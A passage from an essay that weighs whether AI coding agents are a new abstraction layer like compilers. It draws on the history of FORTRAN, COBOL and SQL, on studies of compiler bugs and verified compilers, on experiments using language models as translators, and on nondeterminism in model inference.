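Backus also blames the promoters. Some had publicised their systems as having "almost human abilities" to understand what users wanted, but the systems turned out to be awkward, slow and full of exceptions. His own team overpromised too. They wrote in their 1954 report that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", a line that Backus later reprinted with an exclamation mark. They also kept telling customers that the compiler was about six months away, until they released it in April 1957.

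### Forty-seven statements

Backus and colleagues describe an early FORTRAN user who took a one-day course in the language, spent some time with the manual and wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The 704 compiled it in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. When he ran the program, the results were wrong. He studied them, traced the mistake to a statement he had written, rewrote that statement, recompiled and got correct results. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging, and would not have made the program appreciably faster.

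He did all this without a memory dump, which is a printout of the contents of the computer's memory, and without tracing the program instruction by instruction. To see why he could, consider an example from the same paper, a formula for one root of a quadratic equation:

```
ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A
```

`SQRTF` takes a square root and `**` raises to a power. The compiler calculates `B/2.0` only once and squares it by multiplication, but a user doesn't need to know that. Anyone who knows school algebra can work out that the root for A = 1, B = −6 and C = 8 should be 4. If the program prints 2, and the data are right, somebody most likely typed a minus sign before `SQRTF`.

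The compiler worked as an abstraction layer because the programmer could find and fix his error without reading the machine code. The wrong output pointed to a fault in the source, and he could check what the source meant against what he had intended. If he had also needed to suspect the compiler, he would have had to check about 21 machine instructions for each statement. When he corrected one statement and recompiled, he could also rely on the other 46 to keep their meaning. Someone who rewords a request to an agent and regenerates the program can't rely on the rest of the program to stay the same in this way.

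The case is weak evidence of how well FORTRAN worked on average. Backus and colleagues warn that a single example is seldom a good measure of a system, especially when the system's developers choose it. The programmer could also recognise a wrong answer, a check that a compiler doesn't provide.

The programmer also did not need to predict the machine code, which often astonished even the people who wrote the compiler. It contained jumps that matched no statement in the source, and the same loop statement could produce no instructions in one program and many scattered instructions in another. This supports van Doren's view that people trust compilers because source code has a defined meaning, whatever the output looks like.

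### How FORTRAN spread

Parts of the first release went badly. Backus's colleagues spent a night trying to punch the compiler onto decks of about 2,000 cards and finished only one or two. One deck apparently reached a Westinghouse laboratory without a label or instructions. The staff guessed what it was and tried it on a test program, and the compiler reported a missing comma in a particular statement. The program then produced 28 pages of correct results, with a few formatting errors.

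The compiler had bugs, and tracking them down kept its authors busy until late summer. Users reported problems by telegram, letter and telephone. A coordinator, Hal Stern, passed each report to whoever had written that section of the compiler, then sent cards with the correction to every installation. Eline says nobody can yet make this kind of repair to a language model.

Programs also had a practical size limit. At a 1978 conference on the history of programming languages, George Ryckman of General Motors Research recalled that compiling and testing programs of more than 300 to 400 statements was seldom worthwhile, partly because the IBM 704 broke down too often. In the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*, he credits FORTRAN II with largely removing the limit in 1958 by letting programmers compile a program in pieces. He also complains that the early compiler stopped the whole machine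 when it had trouble with a program, whereas later versions went on to the next one.

Even so, FORTRAN spread quickly. In April 1958, a year after its release, more than half of the 26 surveyed sites with a 704 used FORTRAN for most of their problems, and many used it for at least 80 per cent of their work. By that autumn it was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 or so 704s in use. These figures are only for the 704, although Haldar describes the survey as covering "IBM computers" in general. At General Motors Research, FORTRAN eventually accounted for nearly all computing.

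Backus said people had accepted it so fast for countless reasons, but "mainly it was economics". That part of the comparison holds up well. If agents save enough money, many companies will use them whatever the critics think, as the growth in agents' pull requests suggests. But programmers' greatest doubt about compilers was the speed of the compiled code, which they could check in an afternoon by timing a compiled program against a handwritten one. It is usually much harder to establish whether an agent's code does what somebody wanted.

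### Hopper and the first "compiler"

People who compare the debates over compilers and AI coding agents often cite Grace Hopper, who led programming research for the UNIVAC computer. In *Keynote Address*, Hopper (1978) said the "Establishment" had told her that a computer could not write a program because it could only do arithmetic. In May 1952 she took 200 copies of a paper on her first compiler, A-0, to a meeting in Pittsburgh and brought about 100 home. Much of the resistance she remembered was about efficiency, since the establishment was convinced that efficient programs had to be written in octal, a shorthand for the machine's binary code.

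A-0 built programs from a library of routines, and Hopper acknowledged that it was not a compiler in the modern sense. Programmers already kept routines for tasks such as calculating a sine, but to use one they had to copy it into the new program and change its addresses to match its new position. They often made mistakes copying the routine or adding to the addresses. With A-0, the programmer gave a code for each routine and specified its inputs and results, and the computer copied the routines one after another and worked out the addresses.

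Today a linker, the program that joins separately compiled pieces, does much of this. The historian Paul Ceruzzi, whom Herbert Bruderer quotes in Communications of the ACM, likewise describes Hopper's idea of a compiler as a program that copied library routines into place. *Grace Hopper*, a post on the blog The Shape of Code, finds similar meanings in a glossary that a committee under Hopper produced in 1954. The glossary's definition of "compile" describes something like a modern assembler, and its definition of "assemble" something like a program that links and loads. Backus concluded from a 1954 description of A-2, a later version of Hopper's compiler, that users apparently still had to assign storage locations by hand.

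The resistance to A-0, which did not translate a high-level language, included the belief that a computer couldn't write programs at all. A working demonstration could refute that belief. Few critics of AI coding agents doubt that agents can write programs.

Hopper was also speaking 26 years after the event, and pioneers can misremember. For years Backus said that his team had taken the idea of algebraic notation from a demonstration of Laning and Zierler's compiler. Then he saw a copy of his 1954 letter asking for the demonstration, and the letter showed that the FORTRAN project was already under way. He concluded that historians can't rely even on participants' accounts.

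### Layers that fell short

Hopper's next project was closer to what is now claimed for AI coding agents. In 1953 she proposed that people write business programs in English. Management told her that computers couldn't understand English words. She answered that she didn't expect a computer to understand anything, only to compare patterns of bits. Her group studied more than 500 business programs and reduced them to about 30 verbs. To show that the method didn't depend on English, they replaced the words in a demonstration program with French and then German ones, and it ran just as before. Management was horrified, and her group spent four months promising to stick to English.

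The language that resulted, FLOW-MATIC, became a major source for COBOL, which a committee of users and manufacturers defined in 1959 and 1960. In COBOL, the `share` function might look like this:

```
DIVIDE TOTAL-CENTS BY PEOPLE GIVING SHARE-CENTS
    ON SIZE ERROR DISPLAY "NO PEOPLE"
END-DIVIDE
```

The message may be false, because `SIZE ERROR` covers both division by zero and a result too large for the space set aside for it. A manager could read the code and feel fairly confident about it without knowing this. To know it, the manager has to learn the rules of COBOL, and the English words make those rules easier to overlook.

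COBOL was hugely successful with programmers, but it did not let managers do without them. Haldar reports that companies could train ordinary employees to write useful COBOL in a few months, and that the number of programmers grew. Hopper never wanted unrestricted English as a programming language. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Captain Grace Hopper* (1980), she says that a language with all of English and mathematics would be too big and cumbersome for everyone, and calls for more small languages for particular fields, such as biomedicine.

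In the 1970s and 1980s, vendors sold "fourth-generation languages" partly as a way for office staff to build their own applications. Users of these languages described the report or the data they wanted, and the system worked out the steps. The idea succeeded best in SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

```sql
SELECT name FROM staff WHERE pay > 50000;
```

An SQL query specifies which data to return but not how to find it. The database may search every record or use an index, and most people who write such queries never check. SQL is therefore a real abstraction layer above ordinary programming, with defined rules. But its main users turned out to be programmers and analysts. Many other fourth-generation languages worked only with one vendor's products, and applications that didn't fit the expected forms still needed conventional code.

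Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools generated programs from diagrams. In a press release, Higher Order Software said that one such tool, USE.IT, checked graphic specifications for logical errors and then constructed the source code and documentation automatically. The company argued that requirements, specifications, designs and code were usually written in different languages, and that every translation between them introduced new errors. This is a good argument, but checking a specification for contradictions doesn't show whether it describes what the customer wanted. The diagrams for a large program also tend to become as detailed as its code. Teams often edited the generated code by hand, after which the diagrams no longer matched the program.

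Later attempts to make diagrams executable had mixed results. Most business programmers who draw models in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams, use them as sketches and write the code separately. But engineers who design control systems for cars and aircraft routinely generate C code from block diagrams. Their diagrams already represented equations before anyone compiled them, so the generator had something exact to translate.

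### What the successes leave out

Compilers succeeded despite early resistance, but that is weak evidence that other layers that meet resistance will succeed, because people mostly remember the successes. The Shape of Code's *Evidence for 28 possible compilers in 1957* (2017) cites a handbook that listed more than 110 automatic coding systems from that year and marked 54 of them as compilers. Few programmers today could name more than one or two. Many of the others disappeared along with the machines they ran on, so they didn't become lasting layers, though not all of them were bad designs.

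Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what resistance can and can't tell us:

P(success | resistance) / P(failure | resistance) = [P(success) / P(failure)] × [P(resistance | success) / P(resistance | failure)]

The first fraction on the right is the odds of success before anyone knows how programmers reacted. The second is how much more often they resist layers that go on to succeed than layers that go on to fail. Suppose that 10 out of 100 new layers succeed, and that programmers resist 9 of those 10 and 81 of the 90 that fail. The second fraction is then 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. Of the 90 layers that met resistance, 9 succeeded, which is 10 per cent, exactly the rate for all 100. (These numbers are invented too.)

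Nobody has counted how often programmers resisted systems that failed. But Backus thought his audiences doubted FORTRAN because they had heard "too many glowing descriptions" of systems that turned out to be clumsy. They were wrong about FORTRAN, but if he was right about the cause, their scepticism came from experience and was perhaps not unreasonable.

This removes one argument that agents will succeed, but it doesn't make them more likely to fail. It also removes any argument that they will fail because CASE tools did. The important question is why some layers lasted.

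### Dijkstra on natural language

Edsger Dijkstra, whose remark about precision Seemann relies on, gave the best-known argument against programming in ordinary language. *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (Dijkstra, 1979) disputes the idea that machines should accept English in order to shift work from people to machines. Dijkstra argues that the choice of interface also changes the total amount of work, because communicating across an interface takes work, and a bad one can increase the work on both sides.

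He then says that mathematics stagnated while people wrote it in words and flourished once they had symbols. A formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, which exclude many kinds of nonsense that are hard to avoid in ordinary speech. Schoolchildren can therefore do what once took genius. He concludes that natural language feels natural because it lets people make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He guesses that if computers had accepted only natural language from the start, people would have needed a few thousand years to develop a language formal enough to use.

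The historical argument is rather hasty, since al-Khwarizmi solved quadratic equations in the ninth century in a book written entirely in words. The argument about rules is stronger, because a request to "add error handling" sounds complete and nothing in its grammar shows that it isn't.

Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in natural language would be as hard to build as to use, but companies have since built them and many people use them. When nimbleplum40 (2025) posted the essay to Hacker News, a programmers' discussion site, one commenter wrote that language models had made the argument less clear-cut. At least two points support this view. People who give instructions in English rely on the listener to filter out obvious nonsense, and models can often do this. Dijkstra also imagined a machine that obeyed the English directly, but an agent writes a program in a formal language,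 which a compiler can check and a person can read.

The second reason also limits the case for agents as a new layer. The agent now writes the formal text that Dijkstra valued. If people stop reading that text, they lose the protection he described, except against errors that the compiler and tests catch. To regain it in the requests they write, they would have to make those requests more formal, with fixed terms and worked examples, which is roughly what Dijkstra expected to happen.

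### Parnas and Brooks on what remains hard

In 1985, the software engineer David Parnas pointed out that the term "automatic programming" had kept changing its meaning. In the 1940s it referred to a program that punched the right holes in paper tape when someone typed the code for an instruction, and later it referred to FORTRAN. *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding* (Graham, 2025) cites Parnas's conclusion, via Fred Brooks, that the phrase was always "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than people had at the time. Graham thinks that spec-driven development, in which people write detailed specifications for agents, is following the same pattern.

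Parnas argued that writing a specification is programming if it describes the steps of the computation, and that if it describes only the result, the generated program will usually be terribly slow. SQL had already begun to weaken the second claim, and agents weaken it further, since they often write efficient code from a description that contains no steps. His other objection, that people make mistakes in specifications as well as in programs, has held up better. For missile defence, nobody had the information to write a specification they could trust, and no generator can supply that information.

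Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, divides the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulties lie in working out a precise and detailed set of concepts, which stays the same whatever language people write it in. The accidental ones come from the tools of the day, such as having to think about registers. Better tools can remove only accidental work. If such work is a fraction a of the total and a tool removes all of it, the most that productivity can rise is a factor of

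1 / (1 − a)

A tenfold gain requires accidental work to be at least nine tenths of the job, and Brooks doubted that it still was. He reports that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain, which would mean that those languages removed at least four fifths of the work programmers had been doing. If writing code is now, say, 40 per cent of a project, an agent that wrote all of it instantly and perfectly would raise productivity by a factor of only about 1.7.

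Brooks warns that while a physicist can often ignore details that aren't essential to a problem, the complexity of software is usually essential. An abstraction that leaves it out may therefore leave out what the program is for. This explains quite well why the managers' version of COBOL failed while COBOL succeeded. COBOL let programmers ignore details of the machine that don't matter to a payroll program, but someone still had to specify the overtime rules.

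The calculation assumes that a tool helps only with accidental work, which may not be true of agents. Graham argues that people can now build a throwaway first version, or work out a design by trying alternatives, much faster. Brooks himself recommended rapid prototyping to attack the essential part. An agent can also suggest a concept that the user hadn't thought of. In that case the gain could exceed the formula's limit, but somebody still has to decide whether the concept is right.

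### Conditions that successful layers met

The histories of FORTRAN, COBOL, SQL and the narrower diagram languages of control engineering suggest a checklist of seven conditions for a new abstraction layer. The checklist is based on only a few cases, all of them languages that survived, and some forgotten system may have met every condition and still disappeared. Agents already meet the first two conditions for many tasks, and the disagreement is about the other five.

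1. The layer saved more work than it added. Programming and debugging took up to three quarters of a computer centre's budget when Backus proposed FORTRAN.
2. The resulting programs ran fast enough that few people had reason to write the lower level by hand.
3. Users could learn what the source meant without studying the output. The first FORTRAN manual was 51 pages long, and the formulas in it meant what they meant in algebra.
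4. The layer hid details that users didn't care about and left them in charge of those they did. SQL hides the search for the records but not the condition that selects them.
5. When a result was wrong, users could usually find the cause in the source and correct it there, as the programmer with 47 statements did.
6. Users kept the source and could produce the lower level from it again whenever they liked. CASE tools failed this test once teams began to edit the generated code.
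7. When the translator itself was at fault, someone could find the fault, repair it and send the repair to every user.

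## Tests of compilers, and of language models doing a compiler's job

All the major compilers have bugs, and some of those bugs silently produce wrong machine code. Still, people who compare agents with compilers usually assume that compilers are reliable. When a program misbehaves, programmers look for the mistake in their own code, and they are nearly always right to. Researchers have measured how common compiler bugs are and how much harm they do. Others have given language models the compiler's job and counted the failures.

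### Testing with random programs

Testing a compiler normally requires knowing what each test program should print. Random differential testing avoids this. A tool generates a random program, several compilers translate it, and the tester runs the compiled programs and compares their output. If two of them print 17 and a third prints 42, the compiler that produced the third probably has a bug.

The method works only if the program has a single correct output. The earlier function `sum` may print either `ab` or `ba`, so a difference between compilers there isn't evidence of a bug. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes C programs with only one meaning. The programs avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard, and their results don't depend on any of the 52 matters that the standard leaves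 open, such as the order in which a function's arguments are evaluated. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. If the checksum changes with the compiler or its settings, there is a compiler bug.

Over three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two free compiler systems used to build much of the world's software. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others, and the commercial ones did both within a few hours. GCC's developers rated 25 of the bugs serious enough to hold up a release. In one test, a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255 returned true when compiled with a version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux.

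These bugs were still rare. When Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through successive versions of both compilers, the newest LLVM produced wrong code for 0.0002 per cent of them and the newest GCC for 0.0054 per cent. An LLVM release from a few years earlier had reached 7.5 per cent. Part of the improvement came from fixing bugs that Csmith had found, so a different tool might have found higher error rates in the newest versions.

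The team never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, so a vote among compilers is a good way to check which output is correct. A vote among samples from one language model is much less reliable. Richter and Papadakis often found that all ten samples agreed on a wrong program.

### Whether the bugs do any harm

Random programs look very little like the ones people write, so a compiler could fail on many of them and still be safe to use. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 45 bugs that LLVM's developers had already fixed. Random testing had found 27, a verification tool had found 8, and users had reported 10. For each bug, the team built 309 packages from the Debian version of Linux, more than 10 million lines of code, once with the bug in the compiler and once without it. Where the two builds' machine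 code differed, they ran the package's own tests on both.

Of the 27 bugs from random testing, 12 changed the machine code of at least one package. The changes appeared in about 6 per cent of builds and affected roughly 0.2 per cent of the functions. Only one of the 27 made a package's tests fail, in the command-line program zsh. The compiler had moved a statement out of a loop, so zsh restored a character in a piece of text before it had finished reading the text. One of the user-reported bugs caused a failure in the database leveldb. The team then tried SQLite, a database whose tests run more than 98 per cent of its code, and found one more failure, in the code that runs the tests.

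A package's tests can miss a change in behaviour. In the 39 packages where the team could measure coverage, the tests ran a median of 47 per cent of the code. But when team members read a sample of the altered machine code and tried to make it go wrong, they found that most changes were harmless or would matter only in very unusual circumstances.

A newer study, *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026), used the same method on programs for zero-knowledge virtual machines. Such a machine runs a program and produces a short proof that it ran correctly, so that other people needn't run it again. The proof covers the machine code, so if the compiler got the program wrong, the result is a valid proof of the wrong calculation. The team counted at least 124 wrong-code bugs that LLVM's developers fixed between July 2024 and September 2026 and that could plausibly affect Rust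 programs. They then took 48 known bugs in LLVM and the Rust compiler and compiled 13 working programs with and without each one. Of the 552 pairs that compiled, 447 were identical byte for byte and 9 differed only in layout. The other 96 gave the same results on every input the team tried, although they had few inputs for some programs. These figures cover only bugs triggered by accident, and the team also found that someone who knows of a bug can sometimes write innocent-looking code that triggers it.

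Language models have made compiler bugs much easier to find. *FeatureFuzz* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses models to combine features of old bugs into new test programs. In 72 hours it found 122 bugs in GCC and LLVM, and developers have confirmed 106 of them. It looks for crashes, which are less dangerous than wrong code because the programmer notices them at once. *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (Lebar, 2026) describes a search for wrong code. In three days, a testing tool written entirely by a model found 40 programs that NVIDIA's low-level compiler compiled incorrectly. Lebar, a compiler engineer, then had agents look for bugs by reading LLVM's source code. They reported hundreds of plausible bugs in an afternoon, at a cost of more than $10,000.

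Lebar had examined only about a fifth of the reports on LLVM's code for Intel and AMD processors, and some of those he examined were mistaken. In one alarming case, though, LLVM could split an operation that has to happen all at once into two steps, which would usually do no harm but occasionally corrupt data. A bug like that could remain in a compiler for years without anyone tracing the damage to it, so the low failure counts in Debian packages are probably slight underestimates.

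### A compiler with a proof

CompCert, the C compiler that Leroy's paper describes, comes with a mathematical proof that a computer has checked. Its main theorem builds on the rule that compiled code may do only what its source allows:

If Comp(S) = OK(C) and S is safe, then B(C) ⊆ B(S)

Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler accepted the source program S and produced the code C. A safe program is one that can't go wrong. The guarantee covers every safe program that CompCert accepts, and no amount of testing could establish that.

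The theorem doesn't cover programs that CompCert rejects. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, so people still need ordinary tests to find out whether the compiler is useful. The theorem also depends on two long definitions, one of C and one of the processor's instructions, which people wrote and could have got wrong. It leaves out some of the software needed to turn source code into a running program, including the assembler, the linker and the libraries.

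Csmith found bugs in exactly these places. Six were in the part of CompCert that first reads the source code, which the proof didn't yet cover. One made the compiler treat −1 as a huge positive number when comparing it with a number that is always 0 or 1. Two other bugs came from the definition of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction has only 16 bits for the number and can't go beyond 32,768. The definition omitted this limit, so the proof was sound even though the instruction was impossible. The assembler rejected it.

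Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no case where the parts covered by the proof generated wrong code. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in the equivalent parts. CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the code that reads the source in response to their reports. Most people still use GCC or LLVM, partly because CompCert doesn't support C++ and optimises less.

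### A check that disappears

The C standard sets no limits on what happens once a program does something undefined, so a compiler can follow every rule and still surprise the programmer. Suppose a payroll program adds a bonus of 100 cents, and the programmer wants to catch amounts that are too large to store:

```c
int with_bonus(int pay) {
    if (pay + 100 < pay) return -1;   /* too large */
    return pay + 100;
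}
```

On most machines an `int` can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If `pay` is 2,147,483,600, the processor's addition wraps round to −2,147,483,596. That is less than `pay`, so the programmer expects the function to return −1.

But C says that the behaviour is undefined when a signed addition overflows. The compiler has to get the right answer only for values of `pay` that don't overflow, and for all of those `pay + 100` is greater than `pay`. The condition is therefore never true in any case that counts, and the compiler can delete the whole line. With optimisation on, GCC typically produces this for an Intel or AMD processor:

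```
with_bonus:
    lea  eax, [rdi+100]   ; add 100 to pay
    ret
```

Without the check, the program incorrectly shows a very highly paid employee as owing the company about 21 million dollars. The programmer should have written `if (pay > INT_MAX - 100)`, which tests for the same condition without overflowing.

Yang and colleagues mention a real case of this in Google's Native Client, a system for running untrusted code safely inside a browser. A routine cleanup of the source code introduced an undefined operation, and the compiler turned one of the safety checks into an instruction that did nothing.

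Undefined behaviour is the closest a compiler comes to an agent's misreading of a request, because in both cases the program doesn't do what the programmer meant. But with undefined behaviour the programmer has broken a published rule, so anyone who knows the rule can predict the problem. GCC and LLVM also have a setting that reports undefined behaviour such as signed integer overflow while a program runs, whereas no setting can report that an agent has misunderstood "add error handling".

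### Builds that differ, and a compiler nobody can inspect

Compilers are deterministic, but two people who build the same source often get different files. The program may include the date and time of the build, which C has a standard way to insert. Debugging information often records the source folder, such as `/home/anna/payroll`, which differs between machines. Build tools may also process files in whatever order the operating system lists them.

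These differences rarely affect what a program does, because most are in labels that the processor never executes or in the position of functions within the file. One exception is in C++, where the order in which the linker receives files can affect the order in which the program sets up their global variables. A program that relies on one order may break under another.

The Reproducible Builds project encourages developers to remove such differences, so that the same source always gives the same file. Several people can then build a program independently and compare the results, and if one copy differs, somebody may have tampered with it. Marcozzi and colleagues used only packages with reproducible builds, because otherwise they couldn't have told the effect of a compiler bug from the effect of a timestamp.

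Comparing builds doesn't help if everyone uses the same compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how to make one in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. First, he changed a C compiler so that it added a secret password to the Unix login program when compiling it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he made a second change. When the compiler compiled its own source, it added both changes to the new compiler. He could then delete them from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source with that compiler produced another compromised compiler, and reading the source would not reveal why. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

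David A. Wheeler later worked out a test for this trick. Someone compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final file should match, byte for byte, the one the suspect compiler produces from its own source. The test works only if the compiler is deterministic. Van Doren's argument that determinism is irrelevant to trust therefore needs a small exception, because identical output gives strangers an easy way to check one another's work. An agent, however, will usually produce different code on each run even when nobody has tampered with it, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

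### Language models as compilers

The most direct way to test the comparison is to have a language model translate a program from a language with defined rules, because the request is then not vague and anyone can run the translation to check it. *The New Compiler Stack*, the survey from January 2026, collects experiments of this kind. In those below, a translation counts as a success if it compiles and passes tests of its behaviour.

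| Year | Model | Translation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Small model trained for translation | Python to Java | 29.9% |
| 2020 | The same model | Java to C++ | 70.6% |
| 2021 | Small model trained on compiler output | C to assembly | 32.8% |
| 2022 | Successor to the 2020 model, trained on tested code | Python to Java | 62.3% |
| 2024 | CodeLlama, with 13 billion parameters and extra training | C to assembly | 91.7% |
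| 2025 | Several general models, translating in small pieces | C to assembly | over 99% |

Almost all of the test programs were single functions. The 2021 result comes from only 64 of them, while the two later results for assembly use ExeBench, a much larger collection, so the differences between the results aren't exact measures of progress.

The 2021 experiment also shows that scoring assembly by how it looks can be misleading. On a larger set of functions, the model's assembly scored 90 out of 100 for resemblance to a real compiler's output and 98.5 for syntax. But about two thirds of the translations in the smaller set behaved incorrectly when run. One wrong register can make assembly useless, even if it otherwise matches the correct version.

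The 2024 team gave special attention to how the model wrote numbers and the labels that mark where a program should jump. The 2025 system, LEGO-Compiler, split each function into blocks or single statements, translated them one at a time while keeping track of the names they shared, and retried when a test failed. It worked for three families of processor but didn't optimise the code. Two early experiments in generating optimised assembly had a success rate of zero, and according to the survey, nobody knows how to extend the splitting method to whole-program optimisations.

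Even 99 per cent accuracy is far below what programmers expect of a compiler. In a project with 1,000 functions, it would leave about 10 wrong. LLVM's error rate in 2011 was about two in a million, on programs designed to be difficult. The figures come from different kinds of test and aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. A compiler is also much faster and cheaper.

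The newest model in the table dates from 2025 at the latest, and developers have released several generations since, so these figures probably understate what models can do now. Better models would presumably make fewer mistakes with registers and labels, but they might still change a program's meaning when translating between languages with different rules. For example, `share(-7, 2)` returns −3 in C because C drops the fraction. The obvious Python version, `total // people`, returns −4 because `//` rounds down.

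*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a similar test from December 2025, in which an engineer asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a C function that adds one to a number. All three wrote a Python function that adds one, and none mentioned that C's numbers can overflow while Python's get longer. The engineer counts this as a change of meaning. But the translation is correct by the rule that compilers follow, because Python gives the right answer whenever C defines one, and C allows anything when the number overflows. A programmer who relied on overflow might get an unexpected result from a C compiler too, as `with_bonus` shows. The engineer concedes that nobody could translate the function exactly without knowing what its author expected to happen.

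Some changes a model makes when translating code don't show up in the program's output. Exaloop's *Can LLMs replace compilers?* gives the example of Python code that reads a long text and produces one word at a time. A model may turn it into code that builds the complete list of words first, which will run out of memory if the text is large enough. A short test would miss this mistake. Exaloop, which sells a Python compiler, gives no figures for how often it happens.

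### A compiler written by agents

Models can also write a compiler instead of acting as one. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on a C compiler for two weeks. According to Slashdot's *Sixteen AI Agents Built a C Compiler From Scratch*, they produced 100,000 lines of code for about $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel, and it passed 99 per cent of a demanding set of tests that GCC's developers use.

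The compiler did worse on random tests. A GitHub user reported that it got 14 out of 101 Csmith programs wrong. John Regehr, who helped to create Csmith, then tested it with a related tool called YARPGen. Whenever the compiler failed, he used another program to shrink the test to a few lines and gave those lines to OpenAI's agent Codex, with GCC and LLVM as references. Regehr (2026) reports that after 11 repairs, about 200,000 tests with YARPGen and another 200,000 with Csmith found no more wrong code. With 200,000 clean tests, the formula given earlier for samples that all agree gives 95 per cent confidence that the compiler fails on at most about 15 in a million programs of that kind.

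Regehr was impressed by the repairs but not by the compiler. It doesn't optimise, and most of the 11 bugs were the kind people make when they haven't read the C standard carefully. He had almost never seen such bugs in GCC. He says he didn't try to understand the code, so he can't judge the repairs beyond saying that they seem to work. When he accidentally gave Codex a test that contained undefined behaviour, Codex went badly wrong and he had to discard the result.

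Even so, the compiler went from failing on about one Csmith program in seven to no detectable failures, and nobody had to read its code. This was possible because C has a definition, and GCC and LLVM follow it closely enough that their output can be used to check the compiler on any number of random programs. It was also possible because, although agents wrote the compiler, it is now an ordinary program whose bugs stay fixed once repaired.

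### Why people trust compilers that have bugs

In August 2019, LLVM's public list of bugs had more than 10,000 open reports. People kept using LLVM without reading its output, and the Debian experiment suggests that they were right to. Marcozzi and colleagues had expected user-reported bugs to do more damage than bugs found by random testing, since users had met them in real programs, but they found no such difference. They suggest that developers of a mature compiler have already fixed every bug that ordinary code is likely to trigger, so the remaining bugs rarely affect real programs.

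A compiler becomes reliable because so many people use it. If LLVM mistranslated a common kind of loop, thousands of programs would break, and someone would soon reduce the problem to a few lines of code and report it. The developers could check those lines against the language definition, agree that the compiler was wrong, and send everyone the fix. A younger compiler with fewer users has had fewer of its bugs found and fixed this way. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) reports 25 wrong-code bugs in the compiler for Solidity, a language for programs that control money on the Ethereum network. Eight of them had already reached production.

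Many people also use the same coding agents, and a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI can train the next model to avoid mistakes that users complain about. This can make a mistake less frequent, but it isn't the kind of repair that Eline describes. The model's popularity is also weak evidence about any particular program it wrote. After a million people have compiled loops with LLVM, it will probably compile the next programmer's loop correctly. But if an agent writes a payroll program for one company, that company is the program's first and perhaps only user, and will have to find the bugs itself.

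## Experiments that give agents the same task more than once

A compiler that mistranslates a program today will normally mistranslate it the same way tomorrow. Coding agents are less predictable. Several teams have measured how much the agents' output varies by giving one agent the same task several times, or several agents the same specification, and comparing the resulting programs. Some of the differences are due to chance, and others arise because the request left details unspecified.

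### Why the output varies

Most of the variation comes from random sampling of tokens. But commercial services can return different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the top-scoring token.

Programmers usually blame floating-point arithmetic. A computer stores such numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result:

(1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

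1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 1

In the first line, the 1 disappears because the computer doesn't have enough digits to store it alongside such a large number. A graphics processor does thousands of additions at once, and the usual explanation is that they finish in a different order each time.

That explanation is incomplete, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. A graphics processor that multiplies the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times gets identical results each time. But the server's load varies, as Willison (2025) notes in a short account of the post. The server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. One person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people send requests at the same time.

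The effect on any one score is tiny, but it can reverse the order of two tokens that score 14.20001 and 14.20000, and the model then continues from a different token.

Thinking Machines asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. The company then rewrote the arithmetic routines to add up each request's numbers in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch. After that, all 1,000 answers matched. Morph, a company that sells automatic code editing, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34 per cent on its page *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026).

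Only someone who controls the server can make this repair, and it doesn't cover everything an agent does. Between two runs, a web search may return different pages, a test may time out, or somebody may publish a new version of a library. The repair also doesn't make a vague request more precise.

### How far apart the runs are

In 2023, Ouyang and colleagues gave ChatGPT each of 829 programming problems several times. According to *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues, 2026), the programs varied considerably, and setting the temperature to zero didn't stop the variation. This result is now mostly of historical interest because the model was an early one that couldn't run and correct its code.

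*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs of agents repeating the same tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. The share of problems solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text. If a new agent scores 2 points higher than the old one, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

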